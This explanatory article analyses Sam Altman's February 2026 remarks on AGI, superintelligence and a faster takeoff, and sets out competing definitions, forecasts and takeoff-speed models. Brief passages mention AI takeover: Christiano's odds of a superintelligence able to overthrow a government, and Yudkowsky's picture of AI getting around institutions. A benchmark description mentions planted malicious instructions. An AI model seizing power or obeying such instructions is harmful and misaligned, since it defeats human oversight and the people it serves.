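# Sam Altman's February 2026 remarks on a faster AI takeoff and on AI speeding up OpenAI's research

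## What Altman said in New Delhi, and what reporters inferred

On 20 February 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience in New Delhi that artificial general intelligence was "pretty close" and superintelligence "not that far off", and that he expected a faster "takeoff" than he once had. Some press reports added that OpenAI's own AI was already speeding up the company's research. OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is one of the frontier labs, the few firms that train the most capable AI models. Altman co-founded the company, according to Stanford eCorner's interview with him, *The Possibilities of AI* (2024).

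Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that clearly outperforms the best humans, or the best human organisations, at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, so a faster takeoff is a shorter one. These definitions are rough, and Altman has not always used the words the same way.

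### An hour at Express Adda

Altman was in New Delhi for the India AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series of international meetings on AI that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. In his keynote there on 19 February, Outlook Business reported, he put early versions of true superintelligence perhaps a couple of years away. He gave the interview separately, on the summit's sidelines, as a session of Express Adda, the newspaper The Indian Express's series of live conversations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). Anant Goenka of The Indian Express asked more than forty questions in about an hour, by the count in Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), an unofficial summary. That is an average of a minute and a half per question at most, which left little time to define terms.

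Altman opened by saying that a year earlier AI had done "okay" at high school maths. By the summer, he said, it was competing in the hardest international competitions, and in the week before the interview an OpenAI model had solved seven of ten unsolved research problems that professional mathematicians had posed. He said that programming tools had also advanced, from completing a programmer's code to building an entire application from a typed idea, as OpenAI's coding agent Codex does. About fourteen minutes in, he ruled out data centres in space as a serious prospect for this decade, and shortly after twenty minutes he said that he did not want the world to have only one AI company.

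Altman's remarks on takeoff, AGI and superintelligence all fell within a little over three minutes. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, from the technology news site The Decoder, places takeoff at 38:45 in the video, AGI at 41:07 and superintelligence at 41:53. These timestamps do not match the publisher's podcast version, Express Audio's *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), so the remarks are easier to check in the video. The podcast lasts 50 minutes and 28 seconds, while The Decoder timed one of Altman's later answers at 55:26.

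### The question about Anthropic's "safety chief"

Altman made the takeoff remark when Goenka asked him about the recent resignation of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, a rival lab that makes the Claude models. Summaries of the interview call Sharma Anthropic's "safety chief", which overstates his role. He led the company's Safeguards Research Team, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*. He had joined in August 2023 and resigned on Monday 9 February with a two-page, footnoted letter that he posted on X. The letter drew more than seven million views, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*.

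Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from a "whole series of interconnected crises" as well as from AI, and he argued that human wisdom would have to keep pace with technological power. He complained that he and his colleagues at Anthropic found it hard to let their values govern what they did, and that they "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He planned to become "invisible" and study poetry.

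Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI within a week, including that of Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI research scientist who published an op-ed in the New York Times. In India, The Tribune's *Indian-origin AI safety researcher Mrinank Sharma quits, says world is in peril* (2026) presented Sharma's exit as a prelude to the summit, which was due to open a week later, with Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the expected guests.

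So the audience at Express Adda probably knew the case, and Goenka did not dwell on the letter. According to VibeCodeHQ's *Sam Altman*, Goenka loosely described someone who had decided that AI safety work was hopeless and wanted to go and write poetry. The blog posted its account the same day and has the fullest wording of Altman's reply. "The part of it I agree with is the inside view at the companies", Altman began, meaning the view of what is going to happen. He said that "the world is not prepared" and that "extremely capable models" would arrive soon. He then said, "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought", and called that "stressful and anxiety-inducing".

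Altman seems to have used "inside view" to mean the outlook of people who work inside the labs and know what is coming. In forecasting, the term means a prediction based on the details of one case rather than the track record of similar cases. He said he shared that part of the safety researchers' worry, along with the strain of holding it. He did not say that safety work was hopeless. In the quoted answer, he also did not address Sharma's charge that commercial or institutional pressure pushes a lab's values aside, which could apply to OpenAI as easily as to Anthropic. His words "the part of it" imply that there was another part he did not agree with, but the published quotations do not include his account of it.

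The versions differ slightly on whether Altman was giving his own view when he said the world is unprepared. Most print it as his own flat statement. Stellar Moments quotes him as saying "like the world is not prepared", which makes it a description of what insiders think, and The Decoder also presents it as the labs' view. The difference matters little, because he had just said that he agreed with the insiders. Every version gives the takeoff sentence in the first person and in nearly the same words, so its wording is about as reliable as a quotation from a live event can be.

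Altman did not say how long he now expected the takeoff to last, or had expected it to last before. He also gave no reason in the quoted sentences for changing his mind.

### AGI and superintelligence, two minutes later

According to Stellar Moments, Altman clarified that he had meant superintelligence when he described something as "a few years away", and said AGI was "pretty close at this point". Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026) quotes the same phrase about AGI, while The Decoder quotes only "pretty close".

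About 45 seconds later, Altman gave his reasoning about superintelligence. VibeCodeHQ quotes him as starting from "what I now expect to be a faster takeoff" and concluding that superintelligence "is not that far off". The takeoff is the period between AGI and superintelligence, so someone who thinks AGI is near and the takeoff will be short must also think superintelligence is near. Altman was drawing that conclusion from something he had said three minutes earlier.

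The Decoder's article prints the remarks in a different order, with AGI first, then superintelligence, then takeoff, and leaves out the question about Sharma. A reader could easily think Altman expected a faster takeoff because he thought AGI was close. On the recording, he mentioned the faster takeoff first, as a premise in explaining why people in his industry were anxious.

Later in the interview, at 54:34, Altman said that writing C++ code by hand was "over", and at 54:52 that AI would make big categories of jobs obsolete while barely touching others. He described a large company that planned to spend 2026 on strategy and 2027 getting the organisation ready before deploying AI in 2028, and called such a schedule "a catastrophic mistake". But he also said of employment, in Stellar Moments' summary, that change would come more slowly than people in the AI industry predict, because society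 has more inertia than they allow for. These positions are compatible, because AI systems can improve quickly while offices and labour markets adjust slowly. Someone who believed both would have good reason to call the world unprepared. A "faster takeoff" therefore does not imply that daily life will change just as fast.

### The claim about OpenAI's internal AI

The Decoder wrote that, according to Altman, technology OpenAI already used internally was speeding up development so much that AGI was "pretty close". This is the most consequential sentence in the coverage, and it claims that AGI is near because AI is accelerating AI research. Only "pretty close" is a quotation, though. The rest is the reporter's paraphrase, and nobody has printed the full statement in Altman's own words.

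The article presents this claim at three different strengths. The headline states as fact that OpenAI "accelerates research using its own AI", the opening sentence has Altman only "suggesting" it, and the next sentence reports that he "said" it.

The quotations in The Decoder, VibeCodeHQ, Stellar Moments and Tech Newsday do not contain the claim. Two of these accounts also describe a different argument, which is based on what AI can already do and doesn't depend on OpenAI's models speeding up its research. According to Stellar Moments, Altman called AGI pretty close because current systems can already carry out new research independently, build complex software, and act as doctors, lawyers and scientists, and he said people had simply got used to it. Tech Newsday reports that he said even six years ago most people would have dismissed the idea of AI systems doing original research on their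 own.

Both versions may be right. The Decoder's reporter clearly worked from the recording, since the article gives times to the second, and Altman may have mentioned internal tools in a sentence that nobody else transcribed. Or the reporter may have heard him say that AI can now do research and taken it to mean that AI was speeding up research at OpenAI. These claims differ because a model can do research, such as proving a theorem, without making OpenAI's next model arrive sooner. For now, the claim is The Decoder's, and what Altman said on the point, if anything, is unconfirmed.

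In the same article, The Decoder also wrote that Altman "suggested" OpenAI already had models beyond those it had released. It then quoted him as saying, "We're going to have extremely capable models soon." The inference is fair, given that he also spoke of an inside view at the companies and that labs routinely test models before releasing them. But it goes further than the quotation, in which Altman predicted future models and did not describe one OpenAI already had.

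Winsome Marketing's *Sam Altman Says AGI is "Pretty Close" and the World "Isn't Ready"* dropped the hedges in earlier coverage. It said Altman had "confirmed" that OpenAI was using its models to accelerate its own research, and called this a "recursive loop" that was compressing timelines faster than even he had anticipated. This combines Altman's statement that takeoff would be faster than he had thought with The Decoder's statement that internal AI was bringing AGI closer. It makes the AI the cause of Altman's surprise, but nothing in his quoted remarks supports that link.

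Earlier that month, OpenAI had said that it used its models in its own work and that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped in the model's own development. The Decoder cited that statement. The uncertainty is only about whether Altman, on 20 February, gave faster internal research as his reason for thinking AGI close.

### First reactions

Much of the early coverage was about AI's use of water and electricity rather than a faster takeoff. Fortune (2026) led with Altman's defence of that use, including his reply that claims that each ChatGPT query uses gallons of water were "completely untrue, totally insane". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported the criticism he drew for comparing the energy used to train an AI model with the resources that go into developing human intelligence.

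People who follow AI policy closely picked out the takeoff remark. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser on AI who spoke at the summit, saw a "staggering split screen" between Altman's words and the mood of the delegates. He wrote that people around him had treated it as beyond dispute that frontier progress was beginning to level off, that small, cheap models were rapidly catching up with the largest ones, and that the countries that spread such models fastest would win. In San Francisco, he wrote, people were arguing about whether progress was exponential or even faster. He concluded that most governments were "in active denial", partly because the alternative would upend their plans and partly because elites in many countries regard AGI as an American imperial idea.

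Ball's list consists of his own paraphrases of conversations, so it gives only his impression of the summit. He had also arrived convinced that the labs were right. Another attendee, Elizabeth Cooper, broadly agreed with his account but found less complacency at the sessions on safety. There she heard ambassadors who took the labs' ambitions seriously complain angrily that three to five companies were writing the future while the countries of the Global South had no say in it.

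Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, judged that Altman was "telling the truth here as he sees it." He also thought Altman's expectation was correct, in the sense that it was the right way to bet even though it might not come true. Mowshowitz is not a partisan of OpenAI, and in the same issue he urged the company to fire the lawyers representing it in its court fight with Elon Musk. They had dismissed the computer scientist Stuart Russell as a "doomer" for warning of human extinction, a risk that Altman himself had publicly acknowledged. Mowshowitz was also less convinced by Altman's prediction that people would keep valuing human relationships above those with AI, which he thought was closer to hope. He already expected the kind of takeoff Altman described, and his endorsement rested more on that prior view than on anything Altman disclosed in New Delhi.

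## What Altman counts as AGI and as superintelligence

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nothing in the published quotations suggests that Altman was using this definition when he called AGI "pretty close". In the interview he relied on a much looser standard, roughly that today's AI would have astonished people a few years ago.

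### The charter and the interview

Under the charter definition, a "highly autonomous" system has to work without a person steering each step, and it has to "outperform" people rather than match them. It only has to do this at "most" economically valuable work, so it could still fail at a large minority of jobs. Economically valuable work includes physical work such as nursing and bricklaying, so whether AI that could do every office job would qualify depends on whether jobs are weighted by wages, by hours or by the number of people who do them. The charter does not specify a weighting.

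Along with this definition, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The company would work out the details case by case, but it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. So if Altman meant AGI in the charter's sense when he said "pretty close", a rival lab at about the same stage might already meet the condition.

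OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also gives a shorter definition of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work or autonomy. AGI has since become less prominent in the company's principles, which Altman rewrote in 2026. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up the change from the 2018 charter as "Less AGI, more power question".

Altman argued in the interview that people have simply got used to abilities they would have dismissed six years ago. His argument implies a test, which is showing today's systems to someone from 2020 and asking whether the systems are generally intelligent. The test is useful because it stops people from raising the standard each time AI meets it, but its weakness is that it measures surprise. Someone from 2020 who watched a machine do original mathematics would assume it could also sort a pile of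 receipts, because nearly every person who can do the first can do the second, but this assumption fails for AI.

*Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of almost exactly that. The test, ShellBench, was launched by the OpenClaw Foundation and its partners on 24 November 2026. It consists of 100 chores people might give an assistant, such as reconciling expenses, answering long email threads and booking venues. Each comes with a messy folder of receipts, spreadsheets and outdated records, and some include planted malicious instructions. The best of twelve models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finished 62.5% of the tasks. Across all models, 15.7% of attempts failed at least one safety check. *'Far from human level'* (The College Fix, 2026) reports that popular models scored below 25% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested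 them on job tasks from more than 50 industries. That result dates from July, and newer models would probably do better.

An assistant that fails four errands in ten is hard to describe as highly autonomous, though neither score proves that people would do better on the same tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He said that a lack of basic learning abilities limits how productive current models are. Such systems would probably pass Altman's informal test but fail the charter's.

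The reverse is also possible. There could be ten thousand specialised programs and robots, each better than people at one job, such as driving lorries, running payroll or picking fruit, and unable to do anything else. Together they might outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That would satisfy a literal reading of OpenAI's charter, which uses the plural "systems". Yet nobody from 2020 would call the fruit picker generally intelligent, and none of the machines could do original research.

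Altman's argument also conflicts with his description of AGI as "pretty close." If systems that would have amazed people in 2020 count as AGI, then AGI had already arrived by February 2026. Either he had another requirement in mind that he did not state, or he was speaking loosely, which seems more likely in a rapid-fire interview.

### The keynote of 19 February

Altman had been more careful the day before, in his keynote at the India AI Impact Summit. He said OpenAI believed that, on the current trajectory, the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence". If that was right, he said, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. He called this an extraordinary statement and added, "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration" (Deepali, 2026, *Sam Altman says early superintelligence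 could arrive by 2028*).

He then said a superintelligence would be able to run a major company better "than any executive, certainly me", and do better research than the best scientists. This is close to the usual meaning of the term, which covers nearly all intellectual work, though he named only two kinds.

Altman put no date on that comparison, saying only that a superintelligence would reach this level "at some point on its development curve". Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*, reversed Altman's order, putting the remark about chief executives before the forecast of a couple of years, and commented that this reality was not far off. A reader of that article would conclude that Altman expected AI to outdo every chief executive by about 2028. But he forecast only "early versions" for 2028, and these might still run a company worse than a competent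 manager does. He did not say what an early version would need to do, so OpenAI and its critics could look at the same system in 2028 and disagree about whether he had been right.

Altman used the forecast to argue for spreading control of AI widely. He warned against leaving control with one company or country, and suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes.

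### Counting the thought in data centres

The data-centre forecast sounds easier to check than the one about superintelligence, because it has a firm date and a threshold of one half. But "intellectual capacity" has no agreed unit. One could count how many copies of an AI are running, how fast each one thinks, how many hours a day it works or how good its thinking is. A simple way to combine them is to multiply:

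capacity = copies × speed × hours × quality

Suppose that at the end of 2028 data centres run 100 million copies of a capable model at once. Each copy works around the clock at ten times a person's speed, while each of the world's eight billion people thinks for eight hours a day. These numbers are invented, and only the comparison between the rows matters.

| What one counts | Inside data centres, in human equivalents | Share of the world's total |
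|---|---|---|
| Copies | 100 million | 1% |
| Copies and speed | 1 billion | 11% |
| Copies, speed and hours | 3 billion | 27% |
| The same, if AI work is half as good as human work | 1.5 billion | 16% |
| The same, if AI work is three times as good | 9 billion | 53% |

Every row assumes the same machines, but Altman's forecast comes true only in the last one. The result depends just as much on which people are counted. If only a billion people who think for a living are included, rather than everyone alive, data centres hold 75% of the total based on copies, speed and hours alone.

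Treating quality as a multiplier also overstates what large numbers of mediocre thinkers can do. Two workers who are half as good may well replace one good one at answering routine email, but a million people who cannot follow the mathematics will not help prove a hard theorem, so one person who can follow it is more useful than all of them. Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots. If one copy misreads a chart, the next thousand may misread it too, so asking them all adds less than asking a thousand different people would.

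Either forecast, the one about data centres or the one about superintelligence, could therefore come true without the other. Thirty billion copies of a system as capable as an average office clerk would give data centres most of the world's intellectual capacity by any simple count, even if no system outperformed a good scientist. A thousand copies of a system that surpassed every living scientist would be superintelligence, but they would add very little to the total. Altman's 2028 forecast was about total capacity, but Angelo's article described it as data centres "surpassing the intelligence of most humans", which is about how intelligent each system is.

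At Express Adda, according to Stellar Moments, Altman approached quantity differently by asking how many GPUs, the chips that run AI models, a person would like to have working for them. He said nobody answers less than one, and some say a thousand. A thousand each for eight billion people would be eight trillion chips, far more than anyone could deliver soon. This was a thought experiment about demand, and it measured AI in hardware, as the keynote perhaps did too. But the answer in the table above depends on how many minds each chip can run and how good they are, which can't be inferred from the number of chips.

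### Proving theorems and miscounting mugs

By the end of 2026, mathematics had produced the most awkward case for all these definitions. An OpenAI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours, as Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites progress on that problem, along with a reported formalisation of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. It then shows that the best models still get questions wrong such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming.

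Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, wrote 544 such questions in families of four, each with a starting question and three close variants. A question had to be easy to explain and solvable without any expertise, and a failure by a leading AI model had to look absurd. Of the 18 models they tested, the top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged only 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeated try and on all the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

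These scores probably make AI look worse at easy questions than it usually is. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models available in the spring got it wrong at least once in four attempts, which removed the easy questions that models always get right. The top five models could also solve every family when allowed several attempts, so they were able to answer correctly but did not do so consistently.

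Inconsistency is a much smaller problem in mathematics than in most jobs. A model working on a theorem can fail a thousand times, and if a program can check its proofs, one success is enough. Someone reconciling a company's accounts has to be right at nearly every step. If a job has fifty steps and a worker gets each one right 97% of the time, with nobody catching the mistakes, the whole job will be right only about 22% of the time. This may partly explain why a system can solve a problem that mathematicians couldn't solve for generations and still do bookkeeping badly.

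A machine that proves famous theorems would surely count as AGI under Altman's informal test, unless the visitor from 2020 asked it to count the mugs. It could fall well short of the charter definition, because most paid work rewards reliability and much of it depends on seeing things correctly. It is not yet superintelligence either. "Nearly all intellectual work" would have to include a biologist reading a microscope slide and an engineer checking a drawing, who both depend on their eyes, though there is some force to the objection that counting mugs is perception rather than intellectual work.

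Even in mathematics, the case that AI has met Altman's standard is incomplete. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do those things. Both are right, and they disagree partly about what research is for. AI has a good claim to have reached Altman's standard in parts of mathematics if the best scientists are those who settle the hardest known questions, but it has not reached it if they are those who find the questions worth asking.

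### What other forecasters are predicting

Outside forecasts of AGI and superintelligence range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because their definitions differ. The most precise definition is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

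The institute asked when a majority of its panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Experts gave a 25% chance of AGI in 2039 or earlier if it arrives this century, or roughly 20% without that assumption.

This test is stricter than the charter's because AI would fail it by falling short in a single profession, but easier because it leaves out physical work. It is also stricter than any test Altman applied in the interview, so the panel's 2050 and his "pretty close" don't directly conflict. But the different definitions don't fully explain the gap between the panel's forecast and his keynote. A true superintelligence would beat the best people at nearly all intellectual work. The panel only had to consider a system that beats the top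 tenth, yet it put that more than twenty years after Altman's date for early superintelligence. Unless his "early versions" are very modest, he and the panel disagree about how fast AI will progress.

The panel's record gives some reason to discount its later dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. This happened in 2026. In the 2026 survey, experts expected that by December the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours. Both results concern mathematics and software, where AI has advanced fastest, so they are weaker evidence about professions whose work can't be checked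 automatically.

People who follow the labs closely tend to give earlier dates. Early in 2026 Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible. He means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, a slightly less demanding standard than clearly outperforming them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses a definition based on power. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, there could be a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government. An AI could conceivably do that while still being worse than people at many ordinary jobs.

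Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is among the more cautious forecasters. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If full automation includes manual work, it is a harder target than anything Altman dated, and someone could accept Erdil's date and still expect superintelligence much sooner. The question closest to Altman's was whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20%, while his opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put it above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. They agreed that their odds were not hugely different and that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

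## What a "faster takeoff" means

A timeline is a forecast date for a milestone, such as Erdil's 2040 or Kokotajlo's 2027. Takeoff speed is measured by the time between two milestones. A forecaster can change one without changing the other, though people who talk about AI often confuse them.

### Dates and gaps

A forecaster who expects AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2037 is predicting a ten-year takeoff.

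| Forecast | AGI | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| Superintelligence earlier | 2027 | 2029 | 2 years |
| Both two years earlier | 2025 | 2035 | 10 years |
| AGI later | 2035 | 2037 | 2 years |

Moving only the superintelligence date to 2029 makes the takeoff much faster. Moving both dates two years earlier doesn't change the length of the takeoff. (2025 has passed, but the arithmetic is the same.) In the last row, the takeoff is fast even though neither AGI nor superintelligence arrives sooner than in the original forecast. So a fast takeoff is a reason to expect superintelligence soon only if AGI is also near.

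Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, helps explain the last row. It points out that, for a given difficulty of building AGI, a faster takeoff tends to mean a longer wait for AGI. If the systems that come before AGI are not very useful, they do little to speed up the research that leads to it.

### Altman's sentence

At Express Adda, Altman gave a faster takeoff as his reason for thinking superintelligence is near. The natural reading is that he now expects a shorter gap between AGI and superintelligence. He knew the difference between timelines and takeoff speed, having treated them as separate questions in a 2023 essay for OpenAI.

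A looser reading, which has decent support, is that he only meant AI was improving faster than he had expected. He first used the phrase while agreeing with the anxious mood inside the labs, just after predicting "extremely capable models" soon. That prediction was about the next few models, and he named no starting point or end point for the takeoff. His inference also works on this reading, because faster progress overall would bring superintelligence closer. If he thought AGI was so near that the takeoff had practically begun, the two readings mean the same thing.

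A shorter gap between AGI and superintelligence is still the better interpretation, because he had already discussed AGI separately and needed to explain how superintelligence would follow. The choice of interpretation affects what would count as evidence. OpenAI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem is good evidence that AI has improved faster than most people expected. It is much weaker evidence about the length of the gap, which nobody has yet observed.

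"Faster" is also only relative to what someone expected before. Someone who used to expect thirty years and now expects fifteen believes in a faster takeoff, and so does someone who used to expect five years and now expects six months.

### From Good's explosion to Davidson's tasks

The classic argument for a short gap comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), though it doesn't include a length of time. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*).

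Good's machine is already a superintelligence, so his explosion starts where Altman's takeoff ends. His argument applies to AGI only if a machine no better than human designers could also start the process. That is plausible, but it does not follow from Good's definition. He also did not say how long each new design would take, and if every improvement is harder to find than the last, the explosion could be slow.

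The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long they last. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The two-year takeoff in the table above would be moderate, and a ten-year takeoff would fall between moderate and slow.

Bostrom's curve has several landmarks, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, sets out in order. AI passes human level, and at some point reaches a "crossover", after which most of the work of improving it comes from the AI itself. Later a single system is as capable as the whole of human civilisation, and after that comes "strong superintelligence". Bostrom's formula for the pace along this curve is

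rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom's end point for a takeoff is far beyond the superintelligence in Altman's keynote, which only had to outdo the best executives and scientists. The same progress would therefore be a longer takeoff when measured to Bostrom's end point than to Altman's.

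Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, looked at the world economy instead. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. Recent growth has been around 3%. "Complete" means that the four years must end before the one-year doubling begins. Without that condition, every one-year doubling would meet the test, because it also sits inside a four-year period in which output at least doubles.

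Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the real thing. Somebody will therefore build a slightly worse AGI first, he argued, and it would already transform the world. But a takeoff that he would call slow can still be very fast. If successive doublings of world output take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, the takeoff counts as slow by his test, even though the economy grows eightfold in the last seven years. Bostrom used "slow" only for takeoffs lasting decades.

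Christiano also argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. In a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that "sooner" here means sooner relative to superintelligence. He said people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later, so the large effects they predict are further from the present. Yudkowsky was right to complain about the wording, which again confuses dates with gaps.

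Davidson turned Christiano's test into a ratio by dividing each doubling time by the next one. Doublings that take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years give ratios of 3, 4 and 2. He called ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In the historical estimates he used, the doublings of world output that ended in 1500, 1820, 1870 and 1913 took 539, 223, 83 and 33 years respectively. The ratios between them were all below 3, so even the Industrial Revolution was not a fast takeoff by this standard. In 2023 he expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the transition to advanced AI, and put the chance of one above 8 at more than 20%.

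His main measure, though, counts work. The clock starts when AI could readily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks, and stops when it could take over every one. He weighted each task by pay:

weight of a task = what people earned doing it in 2020 ÷ what people earned in 2020 in total

"Readily" means that fitting the AI into the work would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough chips to replace everyone who does the task, so even a highly capable system automates almost nothing if only one copy can run. Cognitive tasks include the thinking in manual jobs, such as a plumber working out where a leak is coming from.

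This interval ends at AGI, where Bostrom's begins. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson predicted that it would last about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Takeoff would then take about three years by his measure, but a year or less if measured from AGI to superintelligence.

Davidson's simplest calculation treats a takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more compute it takes to train the stronger system than the weaker one, with both counted as if researchers still had only the algorithms of 2020. In his example the stronger system needs a million times more. Spending on training grows at 30% a year, the compute each dollar buys at 40%, and the efficiency of algorithms at 40%. He used continuously compounded rates, which can simply be added, to 110%:

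ln(1,000,000) ÷ 1.10 ≈ 12.6 years

Doubling the speed cuts this to 6.3 years, as does shrinking the distance from a factor of a million to a factor of a thousand. Altman could therefore have come to expect a faster takeoff because he thought research would speed up, or because he thought the gap between AGI and superintelligence was smaller than he used to think. He doesn't say which in the published quotations, and only the first reason relates to OpenAI using AI in its own research.

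### Fast by capability, slow by output

Davidson distinguishes a "capabilities takeoff", in what AI can do, from an "impact takeoff", in what it does to the world. For example, AGI could arrive in January 2028 and superintelligence that December, but governments restrict its use, hospitals take years to change their procedures, and new factories wait for permits and steel. World output doubles between 2032 and 2036, and doubles within a single year for the first time in 2040. This takeoff lasted less than a year when measured by capability, but it was slow by Christiano's test.

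Physical limits could cause a lag like this even without regulation. In Davidson's growth model, an unlimited supply of thinking raises output only about fourfold if buildings, machines and technology stay the same, because thinking can't replace physical materials such as the bricks in a house.

The reverse can happen too. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, describes AI that develops slowly but remains too small a part of the economy to have much visible effect on output until it is nearly powerful enough to take over. A reply to the post worked out when this scenario would fail Christiano's test. If AI can replace people completely, total output is human output plus AI output. The table keeps human output at 100 and compares AI output that triples each year with AI output that grows tenfold a year.

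| Year | World output if AI output triples yearly | World output if it grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 100 |
| 1 | 104 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 100 |
| 3 | 133 | 101 |
| 4 | 200 | 113 |
| 5 | 400 | 225 |

In both columns, output first doubles within a year between years 4 and 5. With tripling, the economy has already roughly doubled over the previous four years, and a little ordinary human growth makes up the difference, so the takeoff is slow. With tenfold growth, output rises only about 13% in the four years before the doubling, so the takeoff is fast. The dividing line is about a tripling each year. Real AI will not replace people so neatly, and anything that limits its use would change the numbers.

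In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky predicted that economic growth would stay ordinary until the world ended abruptly, so output would give no warning. He argued that institutions, rather than technology, now hold back much of the economy. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the wait was bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly affect output. On this view, AI would not noticeably change growth until it was capable enough to get around the bureaucracy, and by then it would be too late to react.

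Altman's forecasts are hard to judge by Christiano's test. Altman expected early superintelligence around 2028. For world output to complete a four-year doubling by then, it would have had to grow 19% a year since 2024, and it has grown far more slowly. The takeoff would therefore count as fast if superintelligence arrived on Altman's schedule and output then doubled within a year, but it might still count as slow if the economy took another decade to catch up. Altman's "faster takeoff" referred to AI systems, and growth figures might not show for years whether he was right.

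### Continuous progress can still be fast

Progress is continuous when each advance is roughly in line with the past trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure well above its past trend, and gives its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. If test scores have been rising by 4 points a year and a new system adds 40 at once, that is a ten-year discontinuity. If scores instead rise by 40 points every year, progress is ten times as fast but there is no discontinuity. AI Impacts was not convinced by any of the arguments for expecting a large jump in AI, but treated the question as open.

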